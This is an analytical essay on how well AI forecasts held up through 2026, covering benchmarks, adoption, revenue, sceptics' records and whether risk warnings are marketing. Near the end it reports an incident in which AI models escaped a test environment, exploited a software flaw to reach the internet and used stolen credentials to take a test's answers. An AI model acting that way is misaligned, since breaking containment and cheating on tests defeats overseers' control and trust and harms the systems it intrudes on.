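In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Many readers accused Todd of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of results with that article, Todd's forecasts as a member of LEAP, and forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public and the heads of AI companies.

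Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only by a little. Todd says that readers would have done pretty well if they had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months.

Todd forecast faster progress than most but still underestimated AI's scores on the hardest tests. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Revenue at AI companies also grew faster than superforecasters expected. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by then, and it did not.

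AI progress in mathematics came much sooner than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium kind was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate. Todd had given a Millennium solution a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

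Todd identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last or fall back to the older trend, so Todd often forecast a rate between the two, and the faster trend held. Todd also misread low scores. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a test on which AI seems to be stuck near zero may be a few doublings from a high score. Hannun makes the same point about forecasters who extrapolate in straight lines.

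This was a self-assessment, and Todd had a reputation to defend against the charge of hype. That matters little for the benchmark comparisons, since the forecasts and the scores are published numbers. The finding about company leaders is less certain. "Six to 18 months" is a rule of thumb about loosely worded statements, drawn from a period of unusually fast AI progress. It might not work in a slump, and it plainly would not have worked for Simon's forecasts.

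### Four misses out of five

Company leaders' predictions have done much worse on the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades the most prominent public predictions about AI against dated evidence. In August 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 predictions. Five had come due, and four of those had missed.

| Prediction | Who made it | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
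| Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years, so training them should stop | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 2021 | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 2025 | Missed |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet with Paul Christiano | 2025 | Hit |

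The tally was the same in September, although the editors now rated three of the open predictions as on track. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The event he got right is the one superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

The grades depend heavily on how the ledger's editors turned each remark into a test. Hinton's prediction was mainly about capability, that AI would read scans better than radiologists. The editors tested adoption instead, counting the prediction as met only if AI had reduced the demand for radiologists or their number by about 2021. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, so by that rule the prediction failed. That is a fair verdict on the advice to stop training radiologists, but it shows little about how well AI could read a scan in 2021.

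Five cases are also very few. If bold predictions came true half the time, a set of five would still contain one hit or none about 19 per cent of the time. The boldest predictions, which have the shortest deadlines, are also settled first. A prediction for 2025 can be judged as soon as 2025 ends, while the prediction by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, that human-level AI was a decade away is still pending. A list of settled predictions compiled in 2026 therefore contains an unusually large share of short-term ones.

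Cautious predictions can also be clearly wrong. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded public forecasts for that year, including one Taylor made in 2023 about a puzzle that required a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions. Taylor had guessed that AI might solve that exact puzzle but would probably still fail at a similar one that people find easy. Taylor marked the guess false, having underestimated how fast language models would improve.

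### Work inside AI companies

The writer and investor Ramez Naam makes the strongest case that the benchmarks are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he accepts the test scores but argues that forecasters have used them to predict how long a task AI can handle in real research work, which the tests do not measure.

METR has not tested every model, so some forecasters estimate the missing time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Todd posted one such estimate. Naam compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their staff use AI. For the same models, at 80 per cent success, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon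 automates AI research, was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

The estimate from benchmarks for the best model available on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

Part of the gap between OpenAI's 12-minute horizon and METR's 27-hour one comes from the success rates they use. The 12-minute figure, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is for a system that has to succeed four times in five, while METR's is for one that has to succeed half the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. At a success rate of about half, then, METR's horizon on benchmark tasks is roughly seven to fourteen times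 as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work, which is a large gap but much smaller than 133 times.

Performance also varies widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model during training, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmark design. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out messy ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly cautions that companies can train AI most easily on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

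Naam lists several objections to the comparison. The index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, may be well ahead of the two companies that have. Some real tasks may also be impossible, which could matter a lot when the required success rate is high. If 15 per cent of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, an AI has to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall.

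If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, putting real research about 18 months behind the charts. The forecast would then be late but otherwise sound. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if that pattern continues, the delay will lengthen every year.

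Whether a company has met a capability goal can depend on how it defines the goal, as OpenAI's own statements show. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on time, by its own measurements. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later it reported that agents working unaided finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Both statements can be true, because a system that completes some long tasks with guidance may still fail many short ones alone. A reader who saw only the September announcement would probably have expected a more reliable system.

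### Why the scores disagree

Todd and the ledger's editors reached nearly opposite verdicts on company leaders, partly because a deadline is a harsh test. Suppose a chief executive promises five things within six months, and they arrive after 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months, the pattern Todd describes. Meanwhile, a panel of experts predicts that each will take five years.

| | Chief executive | Expert panel |
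|---|---|---|
| Prediction | In 6 months | In 5 years |
| Happened by the predicted date | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average error in the date | 6 months | 48 months |

Under the ledger's pass-or-fail method, the chief executive would have four misses out of five and the panel would have a perfect score, although the panel's dates were eight times further off. Forecasters can score better under this method by naming distant dates. The chief executive's forecasts would have been more useful to anyone planning for what AI will be able to do next year.

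Not all of the ledger's real misses fit this example. Amodei's comes closest, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, if not elsewhere. Hinton's prediction got the direction of job numbers wrong, because the number of radiologists grew. The "smarter than any human" prediction is too vague to say how late it is.

The results also depend on who makes the forecasts. The ledger's editors choose prominent predictions, and people become prominent partly by being extreme. The 2022 tournament and LEAP include many people who do not work on AI, some of whom had outdated ideas of what it could do. The AI Digest's respondents were volunteers who followed the subject every week, and their forecasts of test scores were the closest. None of the three groups represents expert opinion as a whole.

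Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people measured. Todd cites an assessment from the group behind *AI 2027* that events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario described, while Naam finds the scenario's task lengths more than a hundred times too long. A scenario can track benchmarks and revenue well and still be far off on messy research work.

Forecasting records since 2021 give little support for a general discount on claims about how AI will perform on well-defined tests, because most forecasters expected too little. A discount is more justified for two other kinds of claim. Dates named by company leaders are likely to be missed, and claims about unsupervised work that are based on test scores can greatly overstate what AI can do, and the gap may be growing.

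### Accuracy and beliefs about danger

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the 2022 tournament partly to find out whether the people with the best records on AI agree about how dangerous it is. It planned to compare each participant's accuracy on questions already settled with their estimates of disasters by 2100.

The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People in the most accurate quarter did not consistently expect more or less danger than people in the least accurate quarter. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy is, so far, limited evidence about whose long-run judgement to trust. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected AI to surpass people at everything by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

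The accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so they did not measure insight into AI specifically. The most and least accurate groups of participants also differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so any link between skill and beliefs about risk would have been hard to detect. Still, the result rules out dismissing a warning on the grounds that good forecasters are calm about AI, or accepting one on the grounds that worried people predicted the Olympiad medal.

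More of the tournament's questions can be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

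## AI adoption and revenue compared with the predicted slump

The hype cycle mostly describes when people buy and use a technology, so adoption is the fairest way to test it on AI. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, reached a mass audience when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) placed it "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations", after which the hype cycle predicts a slump.

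According to Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024), Gartner also expected that, as part of the slump, companies would drop at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after a first trial by the end of 2025. Technology shares were falling at the time, and the journalist Goldman (2024) quoted a Capgemini consultant who expected "a false AI Winter", in which the hype would die and people could concentrate on work.

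The later placements come mainly from Gartner's announcements. BigDATAwire (2025) reported generative AI's position that year, and Hwang covered the May 2026 chart for Digital Today.

| Date | Gartner's placement | What else Gartner reported or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Generative AI past the peak | At least 30% of projects dropped after a trial by the end of 2025 |
| August 2025 | Generative AI in the trough, AI agents at the peak | Fewer than 30% of AI managers thought their chief executive was happy with the returns |
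| January 2026 | AI in the trough throughout 2026 | Worldwide AI spending to rise 44% in 2026 |
| May 2026 | None of 30 generative AI technologies on the plateau | More than half of projects to exceed their budgets |
| July 2026 | AI assistants and applications due on the plateau "soon" | Large language models the most mature technology on the chart |

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Gartner (2025) put them at the peak of its hype cycle in the same summer that it moved generative AI into the trough, although most agents run on generative models.

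Buyers' expectations fell. John-David Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive (2026) in January that expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year". But the technology did not stall during the trough. The best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath rose from 2 to 94 per cent between the end of 2024 and September 2026. By October 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that companies' concerns had moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

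### Spending during the trough

In January, Gartner (2026) placed AI in the trough for all of 2026 but forecast that the world would spend $2.52 trillion on it that year. In May, Gartner (2026) raised the figure to $2.59 trillion. It also raised its forecast for 2026 spending on AI models from 83 per cent above the 2025 level to 110 per cent above it, or more than double.

Sceptics can fairly answer that most of this money does not come from satisfied customers. Infrastructure, such as servers and chips, makes up about 55 per cent of the May total, while the models account for a little over 1 per cent. Lovelock said technology companies had driven the spending so far, and other organisations preferred small projects that save some time or money. Some suppliers also finance their own customers. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, said in 2025 it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI,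 as CIO Dive notes. The totals are therefore stronger evidence of suppliers' confidence in future demand than of existing demand.

Evidence from customers is mixed. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used some kind of AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

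Estimates of how many organisations use AI agents depend heavily on what counts as use. Camunda, which sells software for managing business processes, found that more than seven in ten organisations had deployed agents in 2025, but that only 11 per cent of their intended uses had gone into everyday operation. In October 2026, Gartner put the share of organisations that had deployed agents at 17 per cent. Both figures could be roughly right if most of Camunda's respondents were counting trials. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027.

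### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots failed

The sceptics' best-known statistic dates from August 2025, when a Fortune newsletter reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (Estrada, 2025). The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Investors sold technology shares that week, partly in response. Another Fortune journalist wrote that traders had treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was "not exactly what the research said" (Fortune, 2025).

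Challapally and colleagues reviewed about 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. Fortune's summary, which beSpacific's *MIT report* reproduces, instead cited 150 interviews and 350 employees. The researchers counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had produced a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, whereas Fortune described the successful 5 per cent as achieving "rapid revenue acceleration", a much stricter standard.

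The 5 per cent comes from a set of figures that follow organisations from first interest to working product.

| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The shares are of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Of every 100 organisations, 20 piloted a task-specific tool (second row) and five of those succeeded, so the failure rate among pilots was 75 per cent, not 95 per cent. Fifty piloted a general chatbot and 40 of those succeeded, a failure rate of 20 per cent.

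Even the corrected figure is rough. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5 per cent is two or three of them. Three successes in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 16 per cent, and people who go to industry conferences are not a random sample. The researchers called their figures directionally accurate and noted that organisations may define success differently. They measured returns six months after a pilot, which is early for a tool that requires people to change how they work. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, because it blamed tools that could not remember or learn from feedback and recommended agents that could.

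The study does support the claim that companies found it hard to turn specialised AI tools into visible profit by the middle of 2025. It also found that people at more than 90 per cent of the companies regularly used personal AI accounts for work, although only 40 per cent of companies had bought an official subscription. Companies' financial statements do not show this personal use as a return on AI.

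The first row of the table fits the hype cycle poorly. Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at roughly 30 per cent adoption, but general chatbots had reached 40 per cent in this sample just as Gartner moved generative AI into the trough.

### A sceptic's record

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, a podcast and a popular newsletter, is among the most widely cited critics of the AI business. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026) compares his predictions with what happened. Tsai's *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026) quotes two of the results, on Cursor and the AI bubble.

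| What Zitron predicted or argued | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for Gemini, its AI assistant, was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini reached 750 million users |
| Cursor, an AI coding tool, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
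| The AI bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026" | It had not popped by then |

Luu also looked at Zitron's reasoning. Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and hinted that the company's numbers were suspicious. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated a two-month period as one month. With these errors fixed, the numbers were consistent.

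Luu claims no particular financial interest in AI companies, with money in index funds and some start-ups but relatively little in AI. However, Luu has argued since 2015 that people underestimate AI's ability to replace workers. The most widely cited sceptic is also a loud one, so the record is little evidence about sceptics in general. Tsai quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who complains that financial experts have raised many of the same worries more soberly and get less attention for it.

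Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, objects that people who call a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. The objection has some merit. If AI shares crash in 2027, he will have been right about the crash and wrong about the date by roughly a year, and company leaders make the same kind of error in the other direction. But he named the date himself, and the objection does not apply to his January 2026 statement that the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", which was false when he made it.

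Luu compares Zitron most closely with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who keeps predicting very fast progress and moving the date when it does not arrive. Zitron has done the same with predictions that progress will end. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says that crisp, strong positions attract a following and that the attention pushes people further towards those positions. This incentive can inflate scepticism as well as promises, so a reader who discounts promises because of it should discount scepticism too.

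### The evidence for a slowdown

The sceptics had better evidence by December 2026. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion. Revenue had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders attribute the halt to customers not increasing their spending.

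Annualised revenue is an informal measure that projects a short period's sales over a year, and companies calculate it differently. In September many outlets reported OpenAI's figure as $70 billion. Axios (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would therefore wrongly suggest that revenue had collapsed.

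OpenAI's losses are harder to explain away. It earned about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and Landymore puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion. On those figures, it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned, or about $2.09 using the company's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned, and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its asking price.

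Part of this is specific to OpenAI. Several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, its newest model, and Forlini reports that Google has been taking market share while Anthropic has won many business customers. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering ever, and in early December its shares traded 45 per cent above the offer price. Similarly, customers came to the online toy business after eToys, but they went to other shops. Two months is also too short a period to establish a trend. But a general slowdown in what customers will pay would start in much the same way, and it is impossible to tell the two apart from OpenAI's figures alone.

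A commenter whom Tsai quotes makes a more lasting case against the industry's finances, one that could hold even if AI keeps improving. The commenter predicts that heavy users, especially programmers, will move much of their work to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic will then struggle to earn enough to meet their commitments, and if the new data centres exceed demand, the losses will reach insurers and private lenders.

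Measured productivity gains have also been small. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in AI-exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. The researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 1 per cent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work for hours at a time, so the results reflect weaker tools than companies have now.

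A later survey by Accenture, a consultancy, suggests that better tools had not solved the problem by the end of 2025. CIO Dive reports that more than half of 3,350 employees at organisations using agents said they had lost productivity to poor or misleading output, and that the use of agents fell in the second half of the year.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer an explanation of how models can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly. They call AI "normal" by comparison with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so.

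They separate four processes that people often treat as one. Researchers improve AI methods, companies build products from them, people begin to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work to benefit. Benchmarks measure the first. The last happens only as fast as institutions change, and better models do little to speed it up. Factory owners needed almost forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because the gains came only after they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

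Adoption figures can mislead for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Because most used it only a little, their use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower progress in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

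Their theory fits the record from 2024 to 2026 better than the hype cycle does. It predicts rapid progress on tests, widespread light use and small effects on productivity at the same time, without requiring a collapse and recovery. It is also hard to refute in the short run, because the first few years of fast diffusion can look like the start of a slow diffusion that takes decades.

They also argue from this theory that companies will not hand important decisions to a system that has failed at minor ones, so faults should come to light while the stakes are low. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of accidents and misuse, and they oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few developers.

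Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that people often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as doctors do when they consult a chatbot about a patient. Their more serious objection is that a system able to do AI research would need only one customer, the company that built it. That company would have a strong incentive to reorganize its work quickly, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not delay it.

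Evidence from inside the AI companies partly supports both sides. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while only 17 per cent of organisations had deployed an agent, so the developers do adopt first. But OpenAI's agents were reliable only on short research tasks, which suggests that unreliable output slows AI companies too. Better models could remove this technical obstacle without any change in the rest of the economy.

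In November 2025, people from both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built what they call strong AGI, which would not be normal if it came soon. They also agreed that nobody can yet make AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI is near, but they do not argue that slow adoption proves it would be safe.

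### A slump and the danger

A slump in adoption would be good evidence against some warnings. Mass unemployment from AI would require employers to use it widely and get a lot of work out of it, so the finding that most firms have seen no effect on employment counts directly against predictions that such job losses are imminent. The harm done when hospitals or banks rely too heavily on unreliable software also grows as more of them use it.

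Warnings about biological weapons and loss of control depend on what AI systems can do, not on their adoption or revenue. A single malicious user could be enough for a biological attack, and people could lose control of a system that its developer uses only for internal research, before it has any customers. Commercial success doesn't show that a system is dangerous either, because a product can earn billions by drafting harmless marketing copy.

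A long slump could still reduce these dangers by cutting development funding, but the effect would be slow. Forlini was told that OpenAI holds $130 billion, which would last almost three years at this year's rate of spending without new investment. Bankruptcies would not destroy the data centres, which new owners could buy cheaply and use to train more models. A company short of revenue might release products with less testing to catch up, though it might equally become more careful about its reputation.

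If the sceptics are right that AI companies will lose money, the risk from AI depends on why. If the companies lose money because AI does not work well enough, there is less to fear from it. If they lose money because capable models become cheap enough for anyone to download and run, as the commenter on Tsai's blog expects, many more people will have those models, and no company will be able to monitor their use or withdraw them.

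## The argument that AI risk warnings are marketing

Some of the people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe also run the companies that build it. To many critics this looks like salesmanship, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. If the critics are right, the warnings are part of the hype, and anyone who discounts the companies' promises should discount their warnings too.

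### The critics' case

Lee Vinsel coined the word criti-hype in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He had noticed that many critics of technology accept its promoters' claims of enormous change but call the change harmful. Someone who warns that a social network can control what its users think, for example, is repeating what the company tells its advertisers. Such critics spread the company's claims while appearing independent of it. Vinsel's main targets were journalists and academics. When he appeared on a Vice podcast episode about AI, the host admitted that Vice's own technology desk was often fond of such stories.

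The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar argument about the AI industry in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They group "doomers", who fear superintelligent AI, with "boosters", who promise it, because both believe that an all-powerful technology is coming. Bender and Hanna think chatbots string likely words together without understanding them, so they consider this shared belief mistaken.

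Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, is more concerned with what the warnings hide. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) quotes Whittaker as telling a Lisbon conference that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. Whittaker argues that the public is talking about science fiction while three or four companies openly gather that power.

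The most elaborate version of this argument is in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). Ordinary hype fades quickly, because a promise that a product will transform a market next year can soon be checked. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check them now and investors can go on believing them. Belsunces Gonçalves considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) the prime example, and lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the excitement. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what it would be for, when it would arrive and what it would be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

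In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, a vague forecast that could mean anything from about five years to about fourteen. Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which sells a way of proving who is human in a world full of AI, so he stood to profit from both the problem and a proposed remedy.

In this account, fear and hope both promote AGI. Threats make it seem urgent and inevitable, and let company leaders present themselves as the responsible people to look after it. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such threats "wishful worries", a phrase borrowed from the historian David Brock for imagined dangers that draw attention away from urgent present ones.

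The evidence for deep hype is a set of statements that Belsunces Gonçalves chose from AGI's promoters and critics. Nobody can tell from these whether the speakers were exaggerating, because an honest person who expected a powerful technology at an uncertain date would also sound vague. Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which is the main point in dispute. Predicted dates for AGI also don't always shift to suit investors. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and was still giving roughly that date in 2023. Forecasters can now check many of the steps towards AGI, as the scored forecasts of test results show.

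### Advertising, capture and distraction

The critics are making three separate arguments, and different evidence would support each one.

| Argument | What the warnings achieve | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | They persuade investors and customers that the product is powerful | Companies warn most when they are raising money, the warnings never delay a sale, and staff privately disbelieve them |
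| Capture | They lead governments to adopt rules that established companies can afford and rivals cannot | Companies lobby for rules that burden others and oppose rules that bind themselves |
| Distraction | They draw attention away from the harm AI does now | News coverage, money or regulation for present harms falls as warnings of catastrophe increase |

Capture is short for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

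Only the advertising argument gives a direct reason to think that the warnings are exaggerated. The capture argument gives a reason to be suspicious of the rules a company proposes, but a company could use a real danger to win rules that suit it, as a locksmith might campaign for stronger locks during a wave of burglaries. The distraction argument gives a reason to pay more attention to present harms, but a real danger could also distract people from those harms.

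### Do the warnings sell AI?

The timing of some warnings fits the advertising argument. In October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing" comments, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). The offering still succeeded, so a year of warnings had not scared investors away.

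But investors may have backed Anthropic for its sales rather than its warnings. Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly dismissed warnings like Amodei's. A fair test would compare how much money similar companies raised with and without such warnings, but there are too few leading AI companies to do this.

The words people use for AI can also make it sound more impressive. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe a practice they call glosslighting. A researcher gives a familiar word such as "reasoning" or "hallucination" a narrow technical meaning, the public understands it in the ordinary sense, and the researcher can fall back on the technical meaning when somebody objects. The ambiguity brings attention and funding even if the researcher doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

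Many warnings rely on this kind of vocabulary. Saying that a model "schemed" suggests a plotting mind. Readers can test how much a warning depends on such a word by restating it without the word. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can be described without this vocabulary. OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems and take the answers to a test. These events are on record, and none of them depends on whether a program can want something.

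A reputation for dangerous products has also become more damaging to a company. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the early summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. When Altman warned the US Senate about AI in May 2023, his warning was unlikely to lead to restrictions like these. The advertising argument is therefore stronger for warnings from 2023 than for those from late 2026.

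Many of the best-known warnings come from people with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has spent his career at a university in Montreal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works for a non-profit, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that pausing AI development was not enough and that everyone should "shut it all down". Academics and writers have reasons to exaggerate, since alarming predictions can bring them attention, grants and book sales, but those who want governments to close the AI industry are unlikely to be marketing it.

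Bender and Hanna could answer that such people help the companies without meaning to, by lending scientific authority to the idea that AI is immensely powerful. That may be true, but it doesn't make the warnings less accurate. An academic's warning is more credible if it rests on separate evidence, from testing the models or studying how training works, than if it relies on a company's word about what its next model will do.

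### What it costs staff to speak

People who work at AI companies often own shares in them, so their warnings could make them richer by raising the share price or poorer by leading to a pause. The effect on their jobs is a clearer test of whether the warnings are marketing, because accusing an employer of recklessness can end a career there.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that much fame is itself a reward. Two employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns,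 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considers this the main difference from earlier resignations, because these colleagues were criticising their current employer.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers posted a letter to the company's leaders on a Thursday. OpenAI replied the next morning that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the three had done.

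ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

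If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for taking risks seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it profits from alarm. The case is a dispute about confidential information if OpenAI is right, and the researchers then have a personal reason to describe it as punishment for their concern about risk. Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is true. Either way, the three lost their jobs, and nobody has suggested that they were helping OpenAI sell anything.

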